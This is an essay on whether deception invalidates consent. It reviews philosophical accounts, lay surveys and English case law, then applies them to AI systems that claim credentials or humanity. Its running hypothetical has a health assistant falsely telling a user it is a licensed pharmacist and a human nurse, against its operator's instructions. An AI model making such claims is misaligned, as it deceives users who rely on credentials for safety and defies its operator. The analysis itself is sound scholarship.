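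Dougherty leaves open whether Chloe committed rape and what the law should do about her. In his later review, he mentions that the view may be easier to accept if some nonconsensual sex is only a minor wrong, for instance because it does little harm. But that would make his first premise false, and the argument would no longer show that Chloe did something seriously wrong.

### Control

In *Lies, Control, and Consent* (2018), Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty that even a seemingly trivial lie can invalidate consent, but they think his explanation is wrong and has unacceptable consequences.

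If any deal-breaker invalidates consent, one consequence is a heavy duty to check. A doctor whose patient seems confused after a head injury must make sure the patient can decide for himself before treating him. Two people on a first date would also have good reason to doubt each other's consent, because there is probably something about each that the other would reject, such as a vote in the last election or a remark made at school. They should therefore spend at least an hour going through possible deal-breakers. Dougherty answers that people can talk about what matters to them, and that anyone who has taken reasonable measures has a full excuse. Bromwich and Millum reply that, on his account, reasonable measures would be absurdly demanding.

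They also argue that Dougherty cannot separate invalid consent from regret. Riya disapproves of adultery, learns that Owen is married, sleeps with him anyway and feels terrible. She would have refused if she had known how bad she would feel. It seems wrong to conclude that Owen lacked her consent, since he told her the truth. The opposite problem arises if Owen lies and Riya later finds that she doesn't mind. On Dougherty's account, her change of heart would make her consent valid after the fact.

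Dougherty's later review offers the start of an answer. He treats "would she have refused had she known?" as a rough guide with known counterexamples, and defines a deal-breaker by what the person was actually opposed to when she consented. Riya was opposed to adultery but went ahead, and she had no view about how she would feel the next day. This answers much of the objection about regret, but less of the objection about the couple on their first date, who may be opposed to many things they have never mentioned.

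Bromwich and Millum argue that a lie can control a decision in much the same way as a threat. In their example, Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him. Instead, knowing that he worries about refugees, she says she is collecting for refugee children and keeps the money. She has no more right to lie to him than to threaten him, and either method makes his decision involuntary. The lie invalidates his consent because it hides a fact that would have changed his decision, and she had reason to think it would.

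This account explains the ski case without appealing to an excuse. Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did, so she could not control Courtney's decision by lying, and Courtney's consent was valid. For deliberate lies, this is the most convincing of these accounts, because it protects people's unusual priorities without making every hidden fact a threat to consent. But it also gives people a reason not to find out what others care about. Bromwich and Millum acknowledge this worry about wilful ignorance and address it in separate work.

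### Weak and strong deal-breakers

Some philosophers think a lie invalidates consent only if it distorts the decision badly enough. Joel Feinberg described a spectrum of voluntariness for fraud, similar to the range of coercion from mild pressure to a gun to the head. Manson (2017) uses this idea in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex* to defend a version of the Lenient Thesis.

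Manson argues that a lie need invalidate consent only if it hides a strong deal-breaker. In one example, a man dyes his hair to hide his age from a woman who avoids older men. Had she known his age she would have refused, but his age is a weak deal-breaker because she finds him funny and attractive and might easily have changed her mind. In another, a man lies about his religion to a devout woman who would rather die than sleep with an outsider, so his religion is a strong deal-breaker. Most people care more about who their partner is than about his hair, so everyday lies usually leave consent intact. But a lie about hair colour can invalidate consent if hair colour is a strong deal-breaker for the person deceived, because a deal-breaker's strength depends on how much it matters to that person.

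Bromwich and Millum doubt that lies control people to different degrees. Suppose an older man deceives a woman about his age in order to have sex with her, then tells her the next morning that, had her life gone slightly differently, she would not have minded his age. They imagine her replying, "But you deceived me into sex in this world!" Threats come in degrees because we can ask what someone could reasonably be expected to resist, but a person can't resist a lie she doesn't know about. Their reply works if voluntariness depends on who controlled the decision. It is less effective against someone who thinks that a person who would barely have minded the truth loses less by being misled.

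Manson also objects to the idea that people consent only to partners of a certain type. A patient who agrees to surgery permits any suitable surgeon to operate, so an unqualified person has no permission, but consent to sex is normally directed at one particular person. In another example, a woman leaves a parcel of clothes in the street for Bob, an unkempt man she takes to be homeless but who is really a well-paid professor of logic. Bob is puzzled by the gift but takes it. Manson thinks he wrongs nobody, because the woman meant the clothes for him and was simply mistaken about who he was.

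Bob may seem to have permission to take the clothes partly because he is innocent. If he had dressed in rags and told her he slept outdoors, many people would doubt that he had permission, even though she would still have addressed the clothes to him. So the example is stronger evidence against awareness-first accounts than for leniency toward liars.

Manson sketches a more radical position in his notes, attributing it to a further paper, "Why Deception Does not Undermine Consent". On this view, when someone impersonates a husband or disguises sex as a medical examination, the woman consents to sex with a different person or to a different act. The lie hides the fact that she never consented to what took place, rather than damaging her consent. What she would have decided had she known the truth is not directly relevant. The English courts' close-connection test sometimes gives similar results,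 but it has the same difficulty of deciding which features belong to the act.

### Narrower rights, or a smaller role for consent

*Not What I Agreed To* illustrates the intuition behind much of this resistance with four deceptions, about identity, a condom, a shared interest and a matter of taste. It notes that many people would call the first two cases sexual assault and the last two consensual. In every case the victim would have refused had they known the truth, so critics of Dougherty need another way to distinguish the first two cases from the last two.

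Hallie Liberto limits the rights people have in the first place. On her view, as Dougherty reports it, Jones has a right not to have sex with Smith, and can waive it for any reason, but has no separate right against sex with Smith when Smith has a headache. If Jones agrees to sex and Smith secretly has a headache, Jones has waived the only right involved. In his 2013 paper, Dougherty instead holds that Victoria's rights over her sex life cover every detail of a partner, even a favourite colour. Rights as broad as Liberto's seem sensible in the headache case but too broad when someone secretly omits a condom, which leaves open which details should have a separate right.

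Lazenby and Gabriel focus instead on what information people owe each other. Dougherty summarises their proposal as the view that deception defeats consent to sex exactly when it breaches a duty to disclose information. For example, a person might have to disclose an infection, but not that they were once the victim of a sex crime. Lying to conceal the crime would leave the partner's consent valid, even if that fact was a deal-breaker for the partner. This protects privacy better than the deal-breaker argument does. Dougherty would ask who decides which facts people must disclose, and whether a list of such facts would bring back the ranking of reasons that he rejects.

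Jubb (2017) argues in *Consent and deception* that deception need not seriously undermine consent, and that when sexual deception is seriously wrong, its effect on consent may not be the only reason. For instance, a man who pretends to love his partner for a year betrays that partner's trust, whether or not the partner's consent to sex was valid each time. Dougherty agrees that lies can be wrong in several ways but thinks the missing consent is a further and more serious wrong.

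Jed Rubenfeld argues, as Sommers summarises him in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), that if rape is sex without consent, and lies defeat consent, then a man who lies about his college to get sex is a rapist. Rubenfeld finds this absurd, and infers that rape law must require force and cannot be based on sexual autonomy. Dougherty agrees that the premises conflict with common views of such lies, but concludes that the lies are more serious than most people think. A force requirement is also hard to apply to sex with a comatose patient, who doesn't resist. Defining "force" as any use of a body without permission would cover that case, but would make the law depend on consent again.

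### A falsehood nobody intended

Most of these examples involve a liar. Suppose instead that Mara lets her health assistant read her medical records because it told her it was a licensed pharmacist. She would have refused anything unlicensed. Nobody wrote or wanted the claim about the license, and the model generated it although the operator had instructed it not to claim qualifications. The operator is the party that needs Mara's permission, since its software is reading her records.

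On an awareness-first account based on deal-breakers, Mara has not permitted this, because she opposes giving her records to an unlicensed system and has unknowingly done so. Good intentions might excuse the operator, as ignorance excused Candace, but Mara still hasn't consented. The operator also can't tell from the list of people who tapped "allow" which of them gave permission.

A duty-first theorist has to decide what the operator owed Mara. If its only duty was not to deceive her intentionally, it met that duty and her permission stands. If it also had to take reasonable care that its software did not make such claims, her permission stands only if the operator took that care. This is strange from Mara's side. Two users could read the same false sentence, care about it equally and tap the same button, but whether each had given permission would depend on testing that neither could see.

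Bromwich and Millum's account probably favours the operator, though less clearly than in the case of the skis, where Candace and Courtney were equally ignorant. This operator knows that its software has no licence but doesn't know that Mara believes otherwise, so it is hard to see how it could be controlling her decision through that belief. But if its logs show that the model regularly claims to be licensed, the operator has reason to suspect that some users are relying on this. Dougherty counts taking an excessive risk of deceiving someone as a form of culpability, so such an operator could not excuse itself merely by saying that nobody meant to lie.

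Duty-first and awareness-first theorists disagree less once the operator reads the conversation. If it then keeps using the records and says nothing, it is exploiting a mistake it knows about, and a duty-first theorist can object to that as easily as an awareness-first one. Dougherty thinks the law might let an innocent person like Candace keep using a basement for a while after the truth comes out, but that anyone touching another person's body must stop at once. Mara's interest in who reads her medical records seems closer to an interest in bodily privacy than to an interest in storage space.

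### Deception without intent

It is also unclear whether the assistant deceived Mara. Dougherty's definition requires an intention to cause the false belief. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that people generally think AI systems lack intentions, although recent progress has reopened the debate. Asking instead whether a designer or operator meant to mislead misses influence that emerges from the system without anyone planning it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) borrows a definition from research on animal signals, under which a system deceives when it induces false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit itself. This definition doesn't require human-style intentions, but it does require some benefit to the system, and it is hard to say what an assistant gains from an invented licence.

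Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, drops both requirements. He defines a statement as deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and as manipulative if it does the same to their choices. He wants these definitions to support stricter standards for AI than we usually apply to people. Because the test is based on a statement's effect on its audience, it clearly covers Mara's case. Given decent information and time to think, she would not believe that the app was a pharmacist, so the claim was deceptive whoever or whatever caused it. A literally true statement can also be deceptive if it leaves a misleading impression.

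What counts as deceptive under this definition depends on how ideal the conditions are. If they include every relevant fact, any false statement that people believe is deceptive, even a careful weather forecast that turns out wrong. But the definition might not cover a well-hidden falsehood if the conditions include little more than what the user already has. Applying the definition also requires judging what someone would believe in circumstances she is not in, much as the but-for test requires judging what she would have chosen, and people may disagree with no way to check who is right.

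Tarsney's definition does not determine whether consent is valid. An assistant might deceive Mara about the year it was released, and she might not care. Showing that deception invalidates consent also requires an account of which false beliefs matter. The definition is most useful for setting standards, because a regulator or developer can call an output deceptive without establishing what a language model intends. It is less suited to assigning blame, and liability for fraud still depends on what somebody knew or meant.

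### What lay people judge

Sommers tested how ordinary Americans judge consent obtained by lying. She recruited adults online, mostly through paid survey platforms, and gave them short stories. In each story, one person had a deal-breaker, the other knew about it and told an outright lie, and the first person agreed because of the lie. Most philosophers of consent would call this consent invalid. Participants rated the consent from 0, for no consent at all, to 100.

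In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men and Frank tells her he is single. The average rating was 77, and only 12% of the 100 participants gave a score below the midpoint. They did not approve of Frank. They rated his behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness and his likeability 13. Other lies gave similar results:

| The lie | Participants | Average consent rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
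| A man says he is not married | 100 | 77 |
| A surgeon says insurance will pay for an operation | 97 | 67 |
| Police say they are looking for drugs, not guns | 58 | 82 |
| A researcher misstates the purpose of a study | 51 | 73 |
| A seller says a house has no termites | 48 | 73 |
| A man with HIV denies it and infects his partner | 52 | 49 |

Sommers repeated the first five stories with a nationally representative sample, keeping 231 people who passed an attention check. Most of them thought there was consent in all five.

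Participants may have meant only that the person had said yes, so Sommers compared lies with threats. Some of the 111 participants read that Kevin lied to Ann about being married, while others read that he threatened to reveal her embarrassing secret. Ann agreed to sex in both versions, and an earlier group had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong. The average consent rating was 76 for the lie but 31 for the threat. Participants often explained that the deceived woman still had a choice and the threatened woman did not. In another experiment, 151 people also judged sex less consensual when Kevin had plied the woman with drink than when he had lied.

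So participants did not count every yes as consent. Another experiment suggests that they also gave some, but not full, moral weight to a yes obtained by deception. In it, a surgeon operating on a patient's ankle under anaesthetic also removes a bunion, which she did not want done if she had to pay for it. She has either refused the removal or agreed to it after the surgeon lied about her insurance. The average consent rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie, and participants thought the surgeon who lied deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes. But 42 is still below the midpoint, and 60% of those who read about the lie would have found the surgeon liable for battery, compared with 69% for the refusal, a difference that could be due to chance. These results fit poorly with a simple claim that lay people think lies leave consent intact.

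Sommers concludes that people ask whether a lie concerns the essence of an activity. A lie about something else can seem to leave consent in place, even if it matters more to the decision. This loosely resembles the legal distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement. Sommers also considered whether people were blaming the victim for being gullible, but that would not explain why they judged lies and threats differently, since participants could equally have blamed Ann for sharing her secret.

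Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, reproduced this last pattern with language models. He reran three published experiments, one of them on consent, and collected about 10,000 simulated judgments. Each session started with no memory of the others, so he could randomly assign sessions to different versions of a story, as Sommers did with people. Like her participants, the models treated lies about the essence of a transaction as more damaging to consent than lies that mattered more to the person's decision. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much, and they overestimated some effects and underestimated others.

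Arbel's result supports the view that the pattern is common in how people write and talk about consent, since the models learned from human text. But the models' answers do not count as thousands of separate judgments, and they give no independent reason to think the pattern is morally correct. A model trained on the writings of a society that accepted a bad rule would probably reproduce it.

The same caution applies to the human surveys, and Sommers says that polling people does not reveal what is morally right. Her results do weaken one of Dougherty's arguments. He explains the Lenient Thesis partly as a leftover from moralistic attitudes to sex, but people were just as lenient in cases about termites and insurance. If they are mistaken, the mistake is probably about consent in general. Dougherty could reply that a widespread view can still be mistaken, and the patient's case gives him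 some support, since many of the people who thought the patient had partly consented also thought there had been a battery.

The findings matter in practice because jurors often have to decide whether someone consented, with little guidance. Sommers also warns that people who have been lied to may not complain because they think they gave up their rights by agreeing. But every liar in her stories knew the truth and meant to mislead, so her ratings cannot be applied to cases where nobody intended the false credential.

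## Whether acting on advice is a matter of consent

The operator needs Mara's permission before its software reads her medical records, but she gives nobody permission when she changes her dose, because she makes the decision and takes the tablets herself. If the assistant lied to her beforehand, she may have good reason to complain, but it is not obvious that the lie invalidated any consent.

### The sceptical view

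A sceptic can argue that bad advice only raises questions about reliance and harm, not consent. On this view, anyone who says her consent was invalid should be able to name something the other party did without permission. Mara can do this for her records but not for the dose, because the assistant only gave her advice about the dose, and giving advice doesn't require the listener's permission.

Suppose two people falsely claim to be nurses. One injects a patient with a drug at a clinic, and the other recommends the same drug by phone to a patient who takes it at home. The drug helps both patients. The patient at the clinic can still object that a stranger injected her without valid permission. The patient at home can object to the lie, but the caller did nothing to her that required her permission.

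On this view, an injured user can still sue over a false statement while accepting that acting on it was her own choice. The sceptic's point matters most when the new dose does Mara no harm.

The argument goes too far, though, if it means that whatever people do with their own hands is their own doing. If a host stirs a sedative into some soup and tells his guest that it is plain leek and potato, he drugs the guest, even though the guest lifts the spoon and the host never touches him. Few people would say that the guest merely relied on poor advice. So deception can sometimes turn a person's own act into something that another person did to him, which does require permission. English courts have worked out parts of this reply to the sceptic in cases about sexual offences and homicide.

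### Devonald and Bingham

In *R v Devonald* (2008), a 37-year-old man posed online as a girl and encouraged the complainant to perform a sexual act on himself. Section 4 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it an offence to cause someone to engage in sexual activity without consent, so under the statute a person can do something himself without having consented to it. The defence argued that the complainant had understood the nature of the act. As the Court of Appeal recalled in *BVA*, Lord Justice Leveson answered that the defence had neglected the purpose of the act. The complainant believed he was doing it for a girl he had an online relationship with, and a jury could find that this was a deception about purpose.

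*Devonald* is good evidence that someone can perform an act on himself without consenting to it. It is weaker support for a complaint about advice, because the complainant was also letting somebody watch, and the watcher was a grown man instead of the girl he had agreed to. A sceptic can accept the result but attribute it to the man's lack of permission to watch. That explanation doesn't apply to Mara, because nobody needs to watch her take her tablets.

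The decision also depended on the conclusive presumption in section 76. In *R v Bingham* (2013), the Court of Appeal read that section narrowly, and the judges in *BVA* endorsed this reading. On a broader reading, prosecutors could present almost any ulterior motive as conclusive proof that there was no consent. *Bingham* therefore makes it harder to use a lie about purpose as automatic proof that there was no consent, but a jury can still find under section 74 that someone did not consent to an act he performed on himself.

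Section 4 covers only sexual activity, so neither decision applies to medicines. For other kinds of act, the nearest rule concerns causation.

### Free, deliberate and informed

*R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) concerned a man who had asked for "a bit to make him sleep". According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note on the case in *The Journal of Criminal Law*, Kennedy warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, then prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to him. The man injected himself, handed back the empty syringe and died.

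The House of Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death. The criminal law generally assumes that informed adults of sound mind can decide for themselves how to act, so a person who supplies the means does not cause what they choose to do. Lawyers call such a choice "free, deliberate and informed". In April 2026, the Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* reproduced the central passage of *Kennedy*, including a comparison that the Lords took from the legal scholar Glanville Williams. According to Williams, urging someone to do something, or telling him that he will benefit, may make him much more likely to do it, but does not cause him to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes water to boil.

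Williams was describing advice, so the rule seems at first to favour the sceptic. Someone who advises an informed adult does not normally cause what the adult does in response, even if the adviser hoped for that result.

However, the rule applies only if the adult is informed, and the Lords listed deception and mistake among the exceptions, along with youth, vulnerability, duress and necessity. Nobody relied on these exceptions in *Kennedy*. If the man had asked for a mild sedative, and Kennedy had given him heroin and told him it was the sedative, the man would still have injected himself, but he would not have decided to inject heroin. His uninformed decision would not break the link between Kennedy's act and the death, so a court could hold Kennedy responsible.

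A decision can also be informed without being free. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a man asked doctors in Belgium to end his life because of injuries the defendant had inflicted on him. He knew what he was asking for, but a textbook update from Oxford University Press (2018) explains how his request could still count as involuntary, since it was a direct response to those injuries. A deceived person, by contrast, may be under no such pressure but not know what they are choosing.

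### The Field litigation

Benjamin Field was a student in his early twenties when he met Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher in his sixties. Field later admitted that he had only pretended to be in a loving relationship with him. Farquhar changed his will in Field's favour, and in October 2015 his cleaner found him dead. The probable cause of death was whisky combined with Dalmane, a sedative he took for insomnia. Farquhar drank the whisky voluntarily, knowing what it was. There was no direct evidence of how he came to take the sedative that night, although Field had secretly given him other drugs earlier in the year.

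At his trial for murder in 2019, Field said he had left the bottle as a temptation and gone. The prosecution said he had stayed and given Farquhar the drink himself. The judge told the jurors that if Field had given Farquhar the drink with intent to kill, they could find that he had caused the death even though Farquhar agreed to drink, unless Farquhar knew what Field intended. The jurors asked for clarification of this direction, particularly on how it applied if the two men had been drinking together, and later convicted Field.

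When the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, it relied on an example Field's own barrister gave. A man encourages a weak swimmer into the water by promising to help if she gets into difficulty, but secretly means to let her drown. He could be guilty of homicide, because his false promise hides how dangerous the swim is. The judges thought Farquhar was in a similar position. He believed he was drinking with a partner who would look after him, when Field wanted him dead and would not have called for help. In their view, Field's hidden intention "substantively changed the nature of the undertaking".

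This reasoning resembles the argument that a lie is fraud in the factum, and it faces the same difficulty over how to describe the act. Farquhar knew what he was doing if the act was "drinking whisky", but not if it was "drinking whisky with someone who would keep him safe".

The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, referred the case back to the Court of Appeal in 2025, partly because the cases on deception and sexual consent offered a new argument for Field. The court quashed the conviction in April 2026, but it doubted that those cases were much help and described them as "not entirely coherent". It held instead that *Kennedy* had required the court to allow Field's appeal in 2021. Field's secret wish for Farquhar's death did not change the act of drinking or make the decision to drink uninformed.

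The judges distinguished the case from that of the weak swimmer, who went into the water because of the promise of rescue. Farquhar often drank whisky, and there was no evidence that he thought it dangerous or was counting on Field to help him. Field had deceived him ruthlessly about their relationship, but the judges treated this as the context in which he drank. The jury had not needed to decide whether the deception led directly to the drinking.

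The judges therefore required more than the but-for test. Farquhar would surely have refused a drink from a man he knew wanted to kill him, just as the complainant in *Lawrance* would have refused sex had she known the truth about the vasectomy, but this was not enough in either case.

The judges viewed the sedative differently. If Field gave Farquhar Dalmane without his knowledge, Farquhar did not choose to take it, and his decision to drink the whisky was not fully informed because the hidden sedative made the whisky much more dangerous. But the trial judge had not asked the jury to decide how Farquhar came to take the sedative. His directions had also joined the drink, the sedative and a possible smothering with "and/or", which the Court of Appeal considered a further reason to quash the conviction.

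The prosecution appealed, and the questions before the Supreme Court in *R v Field* (2026) included whether to reconsider *Kennedy*. The justices unanimously dismissed the appeal. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, they held that *Kennedy* remains good law and that someone's decision to drink or take a drug is not uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends it to kill them. Field now faces a retrial.

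In the law of homicide, then, a person deceived only about someone else's purpose can still make an informed decision, whereas under section 76 a lie about purpose can be conclusive against consent. This is partly because Parliament wrote "purpose" into section 76, but the difference also makes some sense. Who a sexual act is for can be a large part of what a person agrees to, while whisky has the same effect on the body whatever the person pouring it hopes will happen.

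Even so, the rule has the uncomfortable result that a person can keep filling someone's glass with whisky in the hope of killing them without legally causing their death. Professor Simester, a critic of the 2021 decision, argues that when one person influences another's crime, the law should treat the first as an accomplice instead of pretending that they committed it. Accomplice liability would not apply here, because drinking too much is not a crime. The Lords accepted this consequence in *Kennedy*.

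### Assumption of risk

Tort law comes closer to treating reliance as a kind of consent. Under the defence of assumption of risk, a person who knowingly and voluntarily accepts a danger may lose the right to sue whoever carelessly exposed them to it. For example, a man who accepts a lift after the driver warns him that the brakes are failing may give up his right to sue over the brakes. This is much like giving permission, because it releases the driver from a duty. In the same way, Mara might give up a possible claim against the operator by taking the tablets, even though she doesn't have to give anyone permission in order to take them.

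Under section 496D of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person assumes a risk only if they know it exists and appreciate that it is unreasonable. A passenger who accepted the risk of bad brakes did not accept the risk of a drunk driver if the driver hid his drinking. Similar reasoning underlies the English ruling on undisclosed HIV, which held that consent to sex did not include consent to infection. Mara may accept that any change of medicine can have side effects, but if she believes a nurse worked out her dose, she has not accepted the risk that software made it up.

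Deception defeats the defence in such a case, but Mara would still have to show that the operator owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness injured her. The defence also matters less than it once did in many American states, where courts now treat an unwise decision to run a known risk as a reason to reduce damages rather than refuse them.

### When reliance is non-consensual

The soup, the swimmer and the hidden sedative suggest a test with two conditions. A person's reliance on false advice is non-consensual if she acts because the advice hides what she is doing to herself or how dangerous it is, and if someone responsible for the advice knows this and lets her go ahead. Whoever is responsible is then doing something to her, through her own actions, without her permission. If the falsehood concerns something else, or nobody responsible knows about it, her reliance is only mistaken,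 though she may still have a strong complaint about a lie or an injury.

The courts have not gone this far. *Kennedy* and *Field* are about who caused a death, and the Lords warned in *Kennedy* against applying one idea of causation mechanically in every area of law.

The requirement that somebody knows is the most debatable part of the test. An awareness-first theorist would object, correctly, that the person taking the medicine understands no more when the error is innocent. A patient has likewise not agreed to an injection if the nurse gives the wrong drug by accident, because the nurse is doing something to the patient and needs permission whatever she knows. But when someone takes a medicine herself, we need a reason to treat her act as somebody else's, and an honest mistake does not seem to be one. A man who misreads a label and tells his friend that some sleeping pills are for hay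 fever has not drugged her, although he has given her bad advice.

An operator that knows its assistant often gets doses wrong but leaves it running is harder to classify. The operator knows that some users will unknowingly take a dangerous dose, but not which users. If the errors are frequent and serious, the operator seems more like the host with the soup than the man who misread the label.

The assistant told Mara four falsehoods, all about itself or the operator. She knows which tablets she is taking and how many. If the new dose is about as safe as she thinks, her decision to take it was informed, even if she would have ignored the advice had she known it came from software. Her reliance was mistaken, and she can complain about the lie, but nobody used the tablets to do anything to her.

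The claim to be a licensed nurse could change this, because people use credentials to judge safety. If the dose is dangerous and Mara thinks it is safe only because she believes a nurse chose it, she does not understand what she is doing to herself. Her reliance is non-consensual if the operator knows about both the danger and her mistake but lets her continue. If nobody suspected the error, her complaint is that the advice was careless.

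A false promise of supervision could matter even when the dose is reasonable. Suppose the assistant tells Mara that a nurse will check her blood pressure readings every evening and call her if anything looks wrong, and she tries the new dose for that reason. There is no nurse, so the change is riskier than she thinks. If the operator knowingly wrote that false promise into the assistant's instructions, the operator exposed her to a danger she had not agreed to face, even if her readings stay normal.

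## AI that claims to be human or a particular person

Mara's assistant tells her that it is a human nurse. Leaving aside the nursing qualification, software might claim only to be human, pose as someone the user already knows, or present itself as an invented person with a name, a job and a childhood. Posing as someone the user knows undermines consent the most.

### Posing as someone the user knows

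Suppose software that imitates a woman's brother texts her to ask for the code to her front door, and she sends it. Her permission covers only her brother, so whoever runs the software can't use it. We don't have to work out how much the lie mattered to her, because she never agreed to admit this person. Heesen (2026), in *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, lists clones of real people, living and dead, among the systems now in use.

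In English criminal law, intentionally impersonating "a person known personally to the complainant" is one of the two deceptions that conclusively rule out consent under section 76 of the Sexual Offences Act, *Conclusive presumptions about consent*. The official notes to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* (2003) give the example of a man who impersonates the complainant's partner.

The rule is narrow even within sexual offences. It would not cover a bot posing as a film star the complainant had never met, and it probably doesn't cover one posing as an invented stranger. In *Devonald*, where a man posed online as a girl, the prosecution relied on both parts of section 76, according to the judgment published by The National Archives. But the passage the judges in *BVA* recalled was about the purpose of the act, not impersonation.

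A false identity can also make a contract void. In *Shogun Finance Limited v Hudson*, a man used a stolen driving licence to buy a car on credit, sold it to Mr Hudson and disappeared. The House of Lords held by three to two that the car still belonged to the finance company. According to the legal commentary site Mondaq, the written agreement named the licence's owner, Durlabh Patel. Lord Hobhouse reasoned that because Patel's signature was forged, the company had never received an offer it could accept. Lord Phillips considered the agreement void because Patel had not authorised it.

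The result can be different when people meet, because English courts usually presume that a seller means to deal with the person in front of him. When a crook bought a car by claiming to be the actor Richard Greene, the Court of Appeal treated the sale as voidable, so the innocent person who bought it from the crook could keep it. A chat window is more like correspondence than a meeting, but the cases don't settle which rule applies. In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls asked whether it should matter if the parties dealt face to face, by telephone or by email, and called the existing decisions irreconcilable.

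### Why being human is harder to classify

In the contract cases, courts distinguish mistakes about a person's identity from mistakes about their attributes. A crook who claims to be rich is lying about an attribute, while one who claims to be a particular rich man is lying about his identity.

A user who thinks she is chatting with a human agent usually has no particular person in mind and would be just as happy with another human agent. So her mistake is not about identity in the usual sense. But being human is also unlike ordinary attributes such as wealth or age. People who differ in wealth and age can all take offence, keep a secret, or lose their job for betraying one. Mistaking a machine for a human is therefore a different kind of mistake from being wrong about a person's wealth or age.

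Courts in the contract cases also assume that the deceiver is the other party to the contract. But when a customer buys insurance through a chatbot, her contract is with the insurer. She knows which company that is and is wrong only about whether she was talking to a person or a chatbot.

Sexual consent might be different. In *McNally*, the Court of Appeal held that deception about a person's sex changed the sexual nature of the acts. For someone exchanging sexual messages, the absence of a person at the other end could be at least as great a change. None of the English cases discussed so far had to decide whether it is.

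An invented life story usually misleads the user about attributes, as the large factory on the rivet-wire crook's letterhead did. Someone who asks "Dana" for advice because Dana claims to have recovered from the same illness would have accepted another survivor. After a year of daily conversation, though, he may care about Dana in particular. He then has a specific person in mind, as the woman with the door code did, but he can't have given Dana permission because Dana doesn't exist.

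### Marchegiani's two tests

In the 2024 essay *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, Marchegiani argues that mistaking a chatbot for a person undermines a user's autonomy, the ability to act according to one's own values. Not every false belief does this, so she uses two tests to identify those that do.

Under the intention test, a false belief undermines a person's autonomy in a decision if she needed to know the truth for her choice to match her intention. Someone who boards a train to Cambridge believing it goes to Oxford fails to do what she meant to do. If she boards the Oxford train and is wrong only about where it goes after she gets off, her choice still matches her intention.

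The materiality test comes from *Montgomery*, a 2015 British ruling on what doctors must tell patients. Information is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would take it into account, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. Marchegiani keeps only the reasonable-person condition.

She compares undisclosed chatbots to the "hi mum" scam, in which a stranger texts a parent, claims to be their child and asks for money to get home. The parent intends to help the child and instead pays a thief, so the false belief fails the intention test. It also fails the materiality test, because any reasonable parent would want to know who was asking.

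In Marchegiani's main chatbot example, Smith reports a spam post through a website's help chat, stays polite, and answers questions about how she uses the site. She is polite because she doesn't want to hurt a worker's feelings, but she is talking to a chatbot. She shares information partly because people forget details and can use their judgement about what to keep private. Marchegiani argues that Smith's choices therefore fail the intention test, and that a reasonable person would want to know the truth before making them.

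This is persuasive about Smith's politeness but less persuasive about her answers, since human agents also type what customers tell them into a company's records. But Marchegiani concludes that the false belief undermines the user's autonomy in the interaction more generally, and the tests don't support that because they apply to one decision at a time. If Smith wanted the spam removed and the chatbot removed it, her report achieved what she intended. The same is true of a customer who asks when a shop opens and gets the right answer.

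A user's belief that she is talking to a human matters most when she relies on something she expects only from people. A widower may tell a bereavement line about his wife because he wants someone to feel sorry for his loss. An employee may report her manager to "Priya in HR" because Priya could be held accountable for how she handles the complaint. These users are partly seeking empathy and accountability, which a machine posing as a person cannot supply in the way they expect. Confidentiality is less clear-cut, because an operator can design software to keep information private.

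Some people refuse to deal with machines. Marchegiani's version of the materiality test could miss them because it omits the second half of the *Montgomery* rule, which considers what the other side knows about the particular person. Suppose a customer tells a company that she will not give her address to a bot, and its bot replies that it is human. People can refuse permission for eccentric reasons, and the company has hidden a fact it knew would make her refuse. Restoring the second half of the rule would cover her.

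Neither test alone can establish that consent is invalid. In Dougherty's car lease example, any reasonable customer would consider the owner's true lowest price, yet the lease is still valid if the owner bluffs about it. Marchegiani shows that being wrong about a chatbot can make a user's choice less autonomous. But whether she has still given permission also depends on what she was permitting and how the mistake arose.

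### Whether people act differently when they know

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed what they were at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

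That implies that roughly four in five of those who bought from an undisclosed chatbot would not have bought if told at the start that it was a chatbot. They would have a strong argument under a but-for test, but the English courts have rejected that test for sexual consent, and these customers could still have received the product they ordered at the agreed price. Customers who knew they were dealing with a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was objectively competent. Many were probably avoiding what they expected to be a bad conversation rather than objecting to a machine on principle.

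Luo and colleagues also found that the drop was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call or when the person called had more experience of AI. The drop may therefore be smaller now that chatbots are common.

More recent research has mostly had similar results, but much of it measures opinions. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in total. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), disclosing the use of AI lowered trust whether or not participants had already suspected it. That research concerned people and organisations that admitted using AI, so it is only indirectly relevant to a bot that claims to be a person.

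The evidence on advice is closer to Mara's situation. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which students preferred correct answers from ChatGPT when they couldn't see the source, but showed a bias towards human experts when the answers were labelled. In another study, readers rated identical texts far more highly when they were labelled "Human". A false claim to be human can therefore make advice more persuasive without improving it.

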